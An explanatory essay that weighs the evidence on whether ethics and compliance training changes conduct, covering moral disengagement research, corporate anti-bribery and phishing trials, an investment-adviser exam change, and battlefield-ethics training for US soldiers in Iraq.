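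In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues tested two of these excuses together. They asked participants to punish a group of problem solvers for poor performance by choosing the strength of electric shocks, though no one actually received a shock. Some participants chose the punishment alone, while others believed it would depend on a joint decision. Each participant also received a humanising, neutral or dehumanising description of the people they would punish.

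Participants chose stronger shocks when they shared the responsibility or when the people being punished were described as less than human, and the strongest when both were true. When the shocks failed to improve performance, participants sharply increased them for the dehumanised group. Participants who were personally responsible for punishing people described in humane terms rarely made excuses and uniformly disapproved of harsh punishment.

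The experiment is good evidence that circumstances can make people harsher. It is weaker evidence that excuses are the reason, because the researchers assigned the descriptions and the responsibility at random but not the excuses. Participants who justified themselves punished more harshly, but they may have punished first and looked for reasons afterwards. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, linked a readiness to make such excuses with harmful conduct, but their analysis was correlational, so it also leaves open whether the excuses cause the harm. Webber (2014), in a doctoral thesis on dehumanisation and killing, argued that weaknesses in earlier studies make it less certain that dehumanising someone causes violence. He tried to test the link more directly by varying how human insects seemed to people who were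 to kill them, a task very different from killing in battle.

A course that teaches people to recognise their excuses for breaking a rule could stop them from breaking it if they make those excuses beforehand. If they only make them afterwards, the course might make them feel worse about the breach without preventing it. People probably do both, and an excuse invented after a first breach can make a second one easier.

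Excuses may also help explain why targets encourage lying. *Motivated to disengage* argues that rewards are only part of the explanation, because commitment to a high goal may itself lead people to disengage morally. The word-game experiment gives this little support, because students who overstated their results were no more committed to the target beforehand than those who reported honestly.

Disengagement is not inevitable, even during an atrocity. During the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and the surviving villagers and told his gunner to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. He later said that the villagers had been looking to him for help, and that a child he rescued was about the same age as his own son. Bandura takes this as evidence of the power of seeing victims as fellow human beings. But Thompson did not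 belong to the platoon doing the killing, so he was also free of some of the pressure on its members.

### A simple model of the decision

Economists who study crime, following Gary Becker's work in 1968, commonly assume that a person offends when the expected gain is greater than the expected punishment. Schweitzer and colleagues use a related model of lying in which the costs can also be psychological, such as a worse opinion of oneself. With a moral cost added, a person breaks a rule when:

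B > pS + aM

B is the person's gain from breaking the rule, including any trouble they avoid. The chance of punishment, as the person sees it, is p, and S is the size of the punishment. M is how reluctant the person would be to break the rule if they had it fully in mind, and a is how much attention they actually pay to it, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The numbers below are purely illustrative and come from no study. They assume that pS is 4 and M is 10.

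| Situation | B | a | pS + aM | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 0.5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Breaks the rule |
| After training | 10 | 0.8 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Keeps the rule |
| After training, with more pressure | 14 | 0.8 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Breaks the rule |

Training has the same effect on attention in the last two rows, but it changes the decision only when the gain from breaking the rule is 10. This is one reason a course can work in a quiet office and fail at the end of a quarter. More training of the same kind would soon reach its limit, because even with complete attention the total cost would only equal the larger gain of 14.

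A target mainly raises B, but pressure can also affect the other terms. If a deadline pushed attention back down to 0.5, the trained person would break the rule even at the original gain of 10. Excuses lower M. A superior can raise B further by rewarding obedience or punishing refusal, and can lower p by promising to cover up the breach.

Different kinds of training might therefore protect against different pressures. Reminders and checklists could raise a. Practising decisions under time pressure might raise it more reliably, because people would learn to recognise the situation while hurrying. Lessons about monitoring and penalties could raise p or S, but only while staff believe them. If staff see colleagues break the rule unpunished, their estimate of p will fall again. Discussing the reasons for a rule, or meeting the people it protects, could raise M. Rehearsing how to refuse an order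 might lower B by making refusal less awkward.

Training does not remove a sales target or a patrol commander's power over a trooper's career. If an organisation leaves these pressures in place, its training has to outweigh them. *The Trouble With Corporate Compliance Programs*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that Wells Fargo's policies against opening accounts without customers' permission failed to outweigh such pressure.

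### Where the model breaks down

The model does not explain one result of the word-game experiment well. Students with a paid target held an envelope of cash and paid themselves in private, so they could have kept money for any round without making a false claim. Only one did, taking a single extra dollar. Many more falsely claimed to have met the target and took the money for it. The cash was worth the same either way, but the lie apparently made taking it feel justified. A person's reluctance therefore varies with the excuses available and, as with the prison guard, can shrink with each repetition.

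Orders are also difficult to fit in. We can treat a superior's approval as part of B and the transfer of responsibility as a fall in M, but an order may also change what the person thinks the rule is. A soldier who believes his commander knows something that makes an attack lawful is not weighing the gains and drawbacks of a breach, because he does not think he is committing one.

Ambiguous rules cause the same problem even when no one has given an order. The model depends on people knowing which act would break the rule. They know that shooting a prisoner would, but they often don't know how much harm to civilians is "excessive". An officer may misjudge that despite strong moral reluctance and full attention.

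The model also does not describe people who never notice that they face a choice. Setting a to 0 removes the moral term, but the model still describes someone who compares a gain with a punishment. Some of the hurried seminarians apparently did not make that comparison. A higher penalty for walking past would not have changed what they did unless it also made them look at the man in the doorway.

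## Written policies, online courses and classes in companies

Sending staff the text of a rule is the cheapest training a company can offer, and reading it might help those who would otherwise not notice that the rule applies. Companies also have employees sign a code, watch a video, attend a class or pass an exam. Studies of these methods have produced conflicting results. In one, employees who had just read an anti-bribery policy behaved no better than colleagues who had not. In another, people who had studied more ethics for an exam committed less misconduct years later.

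### Sending staff the rules

A long policy in legal language is hard to read, so a shorter one might teach more. In *Is Less More?*, Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025) tested this by randomly assigning 1,235 employees of an international technology company to four groups. One group read a traditional 19-page policy on bribery, another read a two-page version, a third saw a single illustrated page with the essential rules, and the fourth received nothing. Everyone then answered questions about the rules and about what they thought was normal in the company, and played a bribery game for real money.

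None of the three versions improved knowledge of the rules or reduced bribery in the game, and none did better than the others. Employees took the test after reading, so forgetting can't explain these results. *Study*, the trade blog Radical Compliance's account of an earlier version of the research, adds that employees could read for as long as they wanted.

The employees may have had little left to learn. According to Radical Compliance, the company was about to introduce its first anti-corruption policy but had published a new code of conduct a few months earlier, which people in the comparison group could have read. The test was multiple choice, and someone with common sense could often guess the answer to a question such as which of four situations was not a warning sign of bribery. The experiment is therefore better evidence about adding a policy to what employees already know than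 about teaching them an unfamiliar rule.

It also had limited power to detect small effects. If the groups were about equal, each had roughly 309 people, and the margin of error on the difference in bribery rates between two groups would be up to 8 percentage points. A policy that cut bribery from 30 to 26 per cent could easily have gone undetected. A company might welcome that reduction, since sending a document costs little, but it could not expect a document alone to solve a serious bribery problem.

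Employees who thought bribery was normal at their company were more likely to bribe in the game, whichever policy they had read. Radical Compliance concludes that compliance officers should spend less time perfecting policies and more on hiring, discipline and what managers say about ethics. That may be good advice, but the study does not show that these beliefs cause bribery, because the researchers did not assign them at random. Someone willing to pay a bribe has a reason to believe that everyone else does too, and may hold that belief to excuse the choice.

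Some evidence suggests that changing the belief can change the behaviour. Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2022), in *Social norms of corruption in the field*, put up posters across a medium-sized South African town about how common bribery was and how that was changing. They measured beliefs and bribery in a mobile laboratory before, during and after the campaign, with 311 participants in all, and concluded that such posters can help to reduce bribery. But the study covered only one town and had no comparison group, so some other event could have caused the change. The participants were also members of the public, with no sales target to meet.

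A policy that employees read once might fail because it is too abstract. Gómez Alatorre, Cuñado and Ferrero (2022), in *How to effectively communicate your code of ethics*, tested repeated messages with practical examples at a non-profit Mexican pawnshop chain with 206 branches. New employees already had to read the ethics code and sign a letter agreeing to follow it, but the company worried that they did not know how to use it.

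According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of randomised trials in economics, the researchers chose 103 branches at random and sent their staff seven emails, one a fortnight. Each email explained one of the company's values and gave an example of how to apply it. The other 103 branches received no emails. Choosing whole branches kept the lessons from reaching the comparison group, since employees seldom talked to people in other branches.

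A week after the emails ended, the researchers surveyed staff in all the branches, according to the AEA RCT Registry entry. The survey contained seven short stories, one for each value, and employees had to choose one of three courses of action for each story. The answers of 519 workers provided no evidence that the emails had improved their understanding of the code.

The researchers could not check whether anyone had read the emails, so they measured only the intention-to-treat effect, which can't distinguish a poor lesson from one nobody opened. The survey also asked employees only what they thought they should do, so even a clear improvement would not have established that they treated customers more honestly. There is also some doubt about who answered, because the registry lists a response rate of 95 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 519 answers from a company of about 1,000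 employees.

Both trials suggest that people who already know the basic rules learn little from another text. A study of software engineers likewise found no effect from showing them a professional code of ethics before asking them to make ethical decisions.

### Signing a promise

Signing a policy might work where just reading it fails, because someone who breaks a signed rule also breaks a promise. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Before playing, some took one of 21 honesty oaths that researchers had proposed and selected, and others took none.

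Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. This is unlikely to be luck, because if no oath worked, only about one would have appeared to by chance. But the other 11 had no detectable effect, even though the groups averaged nearly 1,000 people. Experts could not predict which oaths would work best. So a company can't assume that its own declaration works just because another one did.

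Players took the oath immediately before they had a chance to cheat. An employee who signs a code of conduct in January may not be offered a bribe until October, and the trial is weak evidence on whether the promise will still influence the employee by then. The trial is more relevant to declarations people make when they are deciding, such as a statement on an expense claim. The players were also anonymous and could gain only small sums.

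Having people sign a form before they fill it in, rather than at the end, does not seem to make them more honest. Shu and colleagues reported in 2012 that it did, and some government agencies adopted the practice. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a team that included the original researchers, found no such benefit in five related experiments with 4,559 people and a direct replication with another 1,235 (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers published evidence that someone had fabricated data in its field experiment. These experiments compared early signatures with late ones, so they do not show whether signing is better than not signing at all.

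### Classes and videos

Park's (2020) doctoral dissertation at Harvard Business School, *Does Compliance Training Decrease Corporate Misconduct?*, used a large multinational's records of compliance training and alleged misconduct. It found that in-person training affected employees' behaviour, but found no evidence that video training did. The effect of in-person training lasted only two months, and it was weaker where employees had more to gain from misconduct, because they were under high pressure to perform or because public enforcement was weak.

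Park concludes that training can work when employees pay attention, and that it raises their awareness only for a while. Attention could plausibly explain the difference between classes and videos, since an employee can leave a video running and answer emails. But people in a class can also ask the instructor about cases from their own work, and they see that their colleagues are attending and that the company was willing to take everyone away from their desks. They may therefore behave better because they think the company takes the rule seriously, not because they remember the lesson more clearly.

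The company may also have sent different people to the two kinds of training. Many firms give classes to staff in risky jobs, such as dealing with foreign officials, and videos to everyone else. If this company did the same, the classes had more misconduct to prevent and could have appeared more effective than the videos even if both worked equally well. Randomly assigning similar employees to a class or a video would rule out this explanation.

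Allegations are better evidence of conduct than a questionnaire, but training can raise reporting while it lowers misconduct. If a video cut breaches by 10 per cent and made colleagues 10 per cent more likely to report each one, allegations would fall by only 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The finding on videos therefore does not prove that they had no effect. For the same reason, a fall in allegations after a class may understate the improvement in behaviour, as long as the class did not frighten people out of reporting.

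The two-month limit means that annual training has no effect for most of the year. If a class cut misconduct by 30 per cent for two months and then had no effect, the average reduction over the year would be 5 per cent, and a company would need six classes a year to get the full benefit. Morgan Stanley trained the banker Garth Peterson seven times between 2002 and 2008. If the same limit had applied to him, the courses would have influenced him for at most 14 months in total. Repeating a class every two months might not work either, because employees could stop listening to a lesson they had already heard several times.

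The weaker effect under pressure fits the decision model in the last section, in which paying more attention to a rule changes a decision only if that attention outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. It also suggests that training is least effective in the situations where companies most need it.

An experiment on bribery supports a role for enforcement. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) studied 2,506 people in nine countries and found that bribery fell substantially when a monitor might detect, report and punish it. They attribute the fall to participants' belief that the monitor would expose them. The experiment didn't vary training, so it can't show whether courses work better when enforcement is strong. But it suggests that a company with a limited budget should compare the benefit of another course with that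 of another investigator.

### A single session with effects two years later

*Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?* (Warren, Gaspar and Laufer, 2014) studied employees of a bank before and after it introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees observed less unethical behaviour than before the training, had stronger intentions to behave ethically and thought the bank handled ethics better. The bank's norms had also improved.

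Employees also attached more importance to the bank's stated values after the training, but this effect disappeared after the second year. The improvements in behaviour lasted longer. Warren and colleagues argue that this conflicts with earlier theory, which held that people keep behaving better because they have absorbed the organisation's values.

The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the gap between two months and two years. Park used allegations in company records, while the bank's employees reported their own intentions and what they had seen colleagues do. An employee may still give the approved answer about his intentions long after the course has stopped affecting his behaviour. The question about observed behaviour is more informative because people can describe a colleague's misconduct without incriminating themselves. Their answers can also include breaches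 that nobody reported to the company.

Training may even bias answers to that question against showing an improvement. An employee who has just learned that a client's gift counts as a conflict of interest will notice breaches she previously overlooked, so she should report more of them. If employees still report fewer, the true fall may be larger than the survey suggests. But staff who know that their bank has spent money on ethics may want to say that it worked.

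The bigger problem is that the survey had no comparison group. Over two years a bank may also change how it pays staff or lose the employees who behaved worst, and either could improve the answers to an ethics survey. Companies that introduce a formal ethics programme also tend to add other measures, such as a new code or a hotline for reporting misconduct. The survey can show that employees' answers improved and stayed better, but it is much weaker evidence that the session was responsible.

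Training a whole company could still have a lasting effect. When everyone attends, employees know that their colleagues have heard the same message, and may come to expect disapproval for cutting corners. That expectation could survive after people have forgotten the lesson, because they keep confirming it by how they treat each other. It would also reach colleagues who missed the session. A study that compared trained and untrained employees in the same firm would then find little difference between them, even if the training had improved everyone's behaviour.

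The bank study found changes in norms that fit this explanation, and at the technology company, employees' beliefs about norms predicted whether they would bribe. The explanation would also account for why reading a policy alone did so little, since employees can't learn from a document whether their colleagues follow it. To test it properly, researchers would have to randomly choose whole offices or companies for training and follow them for years.

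### Ethics in an entry exam

Researchers have more often studied lasting effects by using rule changes that someone else made. In 2010 the weight of rules and ethics questions in the qualification exam for American investment advisers fell from 80 to 50 per cent, and technical subjects such as capital market theory made up the difference. In *Can Ethics be Taught?* (Journal of Financial Economics, 2020), Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter compared people who had passed the old and new versions of the exam.

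*Study offers first large-sample evidence of the effect of ethics training*, written by Roddel (2019) for the University of Notre Dame, summarises the results. The study used the records of nearly 1.2 million investment advisers and financial representatives between 2007 and 2017. It found that, among people with similar employers, locations, qualifications and experience, those who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had taken the new one.

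The version of the exam that advisers took depended mainly on when they qualified, because nobody could take the old one after it changed. This gives the comparison an important advantage over one between people who chose an ethics course and people who did not. The outcome also came from professional records rather than a questionnaire. Those records miss undiscovered misconduct, but there is no obvious reason why advisers who took the older exam would be better at hiding it.

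However, the new version of the exam also contained more technical material, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ethics content. Advisers who knew more about complicated investments might have sold more of them, which could have led to more complaints. People who entered the industry before 2010 may also have differed from those who entered afterwards, although comparing advisers with similar jobs and experience reduces this problem.

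The older exam was associated with less fraud and theft as well as fewer breaches of technical rules. The researchers argue that the exam changed advisers' idea of acceptable conduct as well as teaching them particular rules, because advisers would already have known that theft is wrong. They suggest that studying the material early prepared people to recognise ethical problems later in their careers. That effect would last much longer than the two months in Park's study.

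This explanation fits the differences between advisers. According to Roddel, the amount of ethics on the exam mattered most for people with no earlier misconduct. It had little or no effect on those who had already misbehaved or had spent several years in the securities industry. Company courses mostly go to existing employees, so the exam result may not be a good guide to how the same lessons would affect an experienced salesman. It is better evidence for training new employees before they learn how their colleagues really behave.

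An exam also requires more of people than most courses do. Candidates must study until they can pass, and they have a strong reason to pay attention because they can't take up the work if they fail. A company could create the same incentive by making promotion or access to clients depend on a serious ethics test, though it would need to guard against cheating on it.

The older exam, which covered more ethics, also made advisers more likely to leave employers with widespread misconduct, including Wells Fargo during its fake-accounts scandal. Leaving may be good for the advisers, but a dishonest firm gets worse if it loses its most scrupulous employees. These departures also complicate the evidence on conduct, because some advisers may have avoided misconduct by moving to a better employer rather than by resisting pressure where they were.

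### Fake phishing emails at a hospital

Companies can observe conduct more directly when they teach staff to recognise phishing emails, which trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful link. A security team can send harmless imitations and record who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Over eight months, they sent ten rounds of imitations to more than 19,500 employees.

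The hospital system also gave its staff an annual course on computer security. Employees who had completed it recently were no less likely to fall for the fake emails than those who had not. If the course had worked for a few months and then worn off, the recently trained employees should have done better, so it is more likely that the course had little effect to begin with than that people forgot it.

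The trial also tested lessons that appeared as soon as someone clicked on a fake link. The researchers randomly assigned employees to receive no lesson or one of several kinds, including static pages of advice and interactive exercises. On average, employees in the groups with lessons failed only about 1.7 percentage points less often than those without, even though just after a mistake should be a good moment to teach.

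Few people paid much attention to the lessons. In about three-quarters of cases they spent a minute or less on the page, and in about a third they closed it immediately. This supports Park's view that training fails when employees are not attentive, and gives reason to doubt that companies can solve the problem by showing the same lesson on screen more often.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later fake email, but people chose whether to finish the lesson, and those who did were probably more careful to start with. The small average effect is more reliable because lessons were offered at random.

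The content of the fake email affected click rates far more than training did. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a link about updating an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the hospital's holiday policy. A security team could therefore make its training look effective by sending a convincing email before the course and a less convincing one afterwards. Any company that tests staff before and after a course can be misled in the same way if the two tests are not equally difficult.

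Phishing differs from bribery because employees gain nothing by clicking. They click by mistake, often while hurrying through their messages, whereas someone who pays a bribe usually knows what he is doing. The hospital trial is strong evidence about whether online lessons help people notice a danger at work, but it can't establish how well training helps them resist temptation. Still, a lesson that fails to make people notice a danger is unlikely to help them resist temptation.

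### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how people learned, what the researchers measured and how much time had passed:

| Study | Training | Outcome | Time after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Written policy | Test and bribery game | Immediately | No effect found |
| Gómez Alatorre and colleagues | Seven emails | Choices in short stories | One week after the last email | No effect found |
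| Zickfeld and colleagues | Honesty oath | Tax game | Immediately | 10 of 21 oaths worked |
| Park | Class or video | Alleged misconduct | Months | Classes worked for two months; no effect found for videos |
| Warren and colleagues | One session | Employee survey | Two years | Lasting improvement |
| Kowaleski and colleagues | More ethics in an exam | Misconduct records | Years | A quarter less misconduct |
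| Ho and colleagues | Online lessons | Clicks on fake emails | Up to eight months | Very small improvement |

Fading over time does not seem to be the main problem. If it were, the studies that tested people soonest would have found the largest effects. But the written policy made no difference even immediately after people read it, and the studies of the bank and the exam found benefits years later. Only Park found an effect on conduct that appeared and then faded. The two months in that study are a reasonable warning about ordinary classes, but a poor estimate of how long training lasts in general.

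Differences in how the studies measured outcomes also don't fully explain their different results. The bank's lasting improvement came from a survey, which is a reason for caution, but the pawnshop survey found no improvement. Among the studies that used records of conduct, the exam had a sizeable effect and the hospital's online lessons had almost none. A survey can exaggerate the effect of training, but it can't produce an improvement when people have learned nothing and aren't trying to please.

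The teaching method explains more of the pattern. Documents, emails, videos and web pages, all of which employees could ignore, had the weakest results. Classes, an exam that people had to pass, and promises made just before a decision did better. But these studies also differed in country, industry and design, so comparing them is suggestive at best. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Park found a difference between classes and videos in the same company, while Köbis and colleagues found none between a long policy and a short one. Together they suggest that a company would gain more by getting its employees to take part than by rewriting what it gives them to read.

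Of these studies, only Park's compared the effect of training under stronger and weaker pressure to perform. The employees in the bribery game could win money, but they had no manager demanding a sale, and the advisers' records do not include what each adviser stood to lose by being honest. The main evidence on whether corporate training holds under pressure therefore comes from a single company's records, in which training had the least effect where the pressure was greatest.

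## Training soldiers in humanitarian law

Soldiers in combat face much stronger pressure than office staff, and outsiders can seldom watch them at work. Most research on whether lessons in humanitarian law change soldiers' conduct therefore relies on what soldiers say about themselves and each other. In 2006, the US Army added questions about ethics to its annual mental health survey of troops in Iraq. Of 1,320 soldiers, 13 per cent said they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 44 per cent agreed that they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

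These findings led to a recommendation for battlefield-ethics training, but nobody had developed a systematic programme by mid-2007, when a second survey, of 2,195 soldiers, produced almost the same figures. The general in charge of one division then ordered a course for everyone under his command. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, evaluated the course in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. They knew of no other systematic assessment of such training.

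### A course built around film scenes

The division's psychiatrist led the team that wrote the course. The other members included a lawyer, a surgeon, a personnel officer and a chaplain. Most of the earlier work they found dealt with prisoners, medical care or extreme dilemmas, such as whether to shoot an innocent child who might give away a secret mission. It offered little help in dealing with the civilians soldiers met every day. In the army's focus groups, soldiers had also said that ordinary PowerPoint briefings did not work and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders and from people who had deployed before.

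The course therefore took the form of a discussion lasting 60 to 90 minutes, in small groups of soldiers who served together. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the lowest ranks. Each leader had a script of questions and main points, and could connect them to problems the unit was facing at the time. He began with the army's official values, the basic law of war and the results of the army's surveys. The group then watched and discussed short scenes from popular films:

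- In *Platoon*, soldiers search a village just after a battle. The group discussed stress and excessive force, and the leader described cursing, needless destruction and the killing of animals as warning signs.
- In *The Patriot*, a civilian cares for wounded soldiers from both sides. The discussion covered looting and the duty to treat wounded enemies.
- A second scene from *Platoon* depicts an enraged attack on villagers, and a 25-second clip from *Black Hawk Down* raises the question of whether a child is a combatant.
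- In *Three Kings*, soldiers can't decide how to deal with a possible enemy. The leader explained the current rules of engagement and the right of self-defence.
- In *Home of the Brave*, a civilian dies in confused street fighting. The group discussed reporting, and why an investigation can also reassure soldiers that they acted properly.

Soldiers talked about these decisions but did not practise them in the field. The brigade held the sessions between December 2007 and January 2008, seven to eight months into a 15-month deployment. It recorded that everyone had completed the course, and 96 per cent of soldiers surveyed later confirmed that they had. The survey is a useful check because units sometimes record training that never took place.

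### What soldiers reported before and after

Warner and colleagues used answers from 397 soldiers in the brigade who took the army's survey in August 2007, three to four months after they arrived. Three to four months after the course, the researchers randomly chose 500 soldiers from the same brigade, and 421 filled in an anonymous questionnaire. Each survey covered roughly three months of conduct.

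| Soldiers who said that they... | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged or destroyed property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Served with people who "ignore" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
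| Met ethical situations they did not know how to handle | 30.0% | 11.2% | Yes |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |
| Would report one for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |

Needless damage to property fell by nearly two-thirds, but the evidence on violence is weaker. Twenty-four soldiers admitted hitting or kicking a non-combatant in the first survey and 14 in the second. On a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5.6 percentage points to a rise of 0.2, so the course may have reduced violence a great deal or not at all. The question about ignoring the rules of engagement is the closest measure of whether soldiers disobeyed binding orders. Only 13 soldiers said yes before the course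 and 11 afterwards, which is almost no evidence of improvement.

Fewer soldiers also said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating someone, though this change was not significant either. This is not necessarily a bad sign, because there may have been less mistreatment to stop. In the first survey, 34 soldiers had seen mistreatment and 20 had stopped it; in the second, 12 had seen it and 12 had stopped it.

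Attitudes to reporting changed substantially, which would matter greatly if soldiers acted on them, because a soldier who expects his comrades to report him has more to fear from breaking a rule. But even after the course, more than a third of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Warner and colleagues did not count how many soldiers actually reported a comrade.

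### Whether the course caused the change

Every brigade in the division took the course, so the researchers could not compare this brigade with an untrained one from the same division over the same months. They argue that without the course, conduct would have stayed the same or become worse. The army's surveys had found almost no change between 2006 and 2007, and in the 2007 survey soldiers who had spent longer in Iraq reported more misconduct and were less willing to report a comrade. The brigade's conduct before the course was also about average for American troops in Iraq, so it was probably not just recovering from an unusually bad few months.

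But the brigade may have seen less combat later in its deployment. In both surveys, soldiers reported combat events from the deployment so far. After three or four months, 50 per cent reported an attack or ambush and 28 per cent had cleared or searched buildings. After ten to twelve months, the figures were 51 and 27 per cent. If few soldiers were searching buildings for the first time in the later months, the brigade may have been searching fewer homes, which would have given soldiers fewer chances to damage property. This is only a possibility, because the percentages do not measure how often the same soldiers went out again. Some other experiences had become more common. For example, the share of soldiers who had fired their weapons rose from 19 to 26 per cent.

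The two surveys also covered different soldiers, and because both were anonymous, the researchers could not track individuals between them. Random selection probably made the groups similar, and they were similar in age, rank and previous deployments. But 79 of the 500 soldiers chosen for the second survey did not take part, and those who had behaved worst had the most reason to refuse. The significance tests also treated soldiers as independent of one another, but soldiers in the same company share leaders and often see the same incidents, so the real margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

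Soldiers may also have learned which answers the army wanted. Warner and colleagues think this unlikely, because the two surveys were equally anonymous and the second took place months after the course. Sealed envelopes and a locked box would have reduced the fear of punishment, but soldiers could still have repeated what their sergeants had told them.

Some of the results suggest that this happened. The share of soldiers who said they would report misconduct rose by 21 to 26 percentage points for each of the six kinds in the survey. The rise for disobeying general orders was about as large as the rise for killing an innocent person, although the course concentrated on the treatment of civilians. Soldiers may have become more willing to report misconduct of any kind, or only more willing to say they would. More than half also agreed with each of nine statements about the course, including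 the criticism that it gave the impression that all soldiers were committing ethical violations. Some may have agreed with the statements regardless of what they said. If soldiers did get that impression, the leaders' opening presentation of survey results may have made misconduct look normal, which could encourage it.

The fall in property damage is too large to attribute to chance, and soldiers had less reason to lie about a broken door than about a beating. The course probably helped, but the survey can't show whether it cut misconduct by the full amount in the table or whether the improvement lasted beyond four months.

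### How strongly combat pulled the other way

Warner and colleagues also measured pressure, giving each soldier in the second survey a combat exposure score from 0 to 45 based on how often he had experienced events such as ambushes, sniper fire and seeing dead bodies. They then looked for factors that predicted mistreatment, which they defined as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking a non-combatant.

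Each extra point of exposure multiplied the odds of mistreatment by 1.07, after adjustment for age, sex, rank, education, earlier deployments, mental health and time off base. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An increase of 7 per cent sounds small, but it compounds with every point. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the main base had an average score of 19.1, compared with 8.2 for the others, a gap of 10.9 points:

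1.07^10.9 ≈ 2.1

This difference in exposure roughly doubles the odds of mistreating someone. If 5 per cent of the less exposed soldiers did so, about 10 per cent of otherwise similar soldiers with the higher exposure would too. The actual numbers fit this pattern, with 16 of the 139 soldiers who were often off base (11.5 per cent) admitting mistreatment, compared with 12 of the other 282 (4.3 per cent).

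Time off base stopped predicting mistreatment once the researchers accounted for combat, which suggests that combat mattered more than how often soldiers met civilians. Combat could make soldiers angrier, more frightened or more willing to blame the population for their losses. However, the combat exposure score also counted firing a weapon and searching buildings, which give soldiers opportunities as well as motives to do harm. Soldiers who were already more aggressive may also have seen more combat.

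Only 28 soldiers in the model admitted mistreatment, so its results for weaker factors are unreliable. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was initially linked to about four times the odds of mistreatment, but the link disappeared when the researchers accounted for combat exposure. They present this as evidence against the common belief that PTSD causes such conduct, but with eight cases of PTSD among the 28, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Depression was still linked to nearly three times the odds, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

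If the course caused all of the fall in property damage, its effect was larger than that of this difference in combat exposure. The odds that a soldier had needlessly damaged property fell by two-thirds, while the difference in exposure only doubled the odds of mistreatment. That would be a much better result than Park found in her company records, where training had the least effect on employees under the greatest pressure. But Warner and colleagues did not report whether conduct improved as much among the soldiers who saw the most fighting, so the average improvement could have come largely from soldiers in safer jobs. They checked only whether the soldiers who saw the most fighting rated the course differently from the rest, and found no significant difference.

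### Choosing between the mission, the troops and civilians

Part of the pressure on soldiers comes from competing duties. Officers must try to win, keep their own troops alive and spare civilians, and they often can't do all three. Bell calls this the "combatant's trilemma" and built his surveys of American officer trainees around it.

The magazine Inkstick illustrates it with an enemy outpost next to a house. The officer can:

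- bomb the outpost, which achieves the mission and keeps his troops safe but endangers the neighbours
- send troops in to fight at close quarters, which achieves the mission and spares the neighbours but endangers the troops
- do nothing, which keeps both the troops and the neighbours safe but leaves the outpost in place

Bell compared three officer programmes, and only the Military Academy's left trainees clearly more willing to risk their own troops for civilians. The two less intensive programmes did make trainees more restrained when they had to choose between protecting civilians and achieving a military objective. A short course may therefore persuade officers to give up some military advantage to protect civilians, but not to put their own soldiers in more danger. The ICRC, which published the full study, also notes that concern for military advantage and for the troops' safety competes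 with restraint.

These answers measure officers' priorities rather than their readiness to break the law. Humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm, and it requires feasible precautions. It does not specify exactly how much danger troops must accept to save a civilian, so a cadet who refuses to risk his platoon to prevent accidental deaths may still intend to obey every rule. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence that training can change how officers use their discretion within the law than that it can stop them from murdering prisoners.

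### Did the academy change its cadets?

According to Inkstick's account of the research, first-year cadets at the academy and in the part-time programme held fairly similar views. This is some evidence that the academy does not attract people who already care more about civilians, though its cadets may still be easier to persuade. But Bell surveyed each trainee only once, so the change may partly reflect differences between one year's intake and another's.

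Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 battalions of the part-time programme who were about to become officers. Those who leaned towards the Democrats generally gave civilian protection a higher priority than those who leaned towards the Republicans. If the political mix of the academy's cadets changed between the first year and the last, their average answers could therefore change even if no individual cadet had changed their mind. Cadets can also finish the same programme with quite different ideas of how much danger to accept to protect a civilian.

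In Bell's other survey, combat veterans remembered academy graduates enforcing humanitarian law more often than other officers, but reported no statistically clear difference in how strictly the two groups enforced other rules. This makes it less likely that the veterans just admired academy graduates, or that the academy produced stricter officers in general, because in either case the graduates should have scored higher on both kinds of enforcement. But Bell blames the small sample for the results that missed significance, and it may also have been too small to reveal a difference in general discipline.

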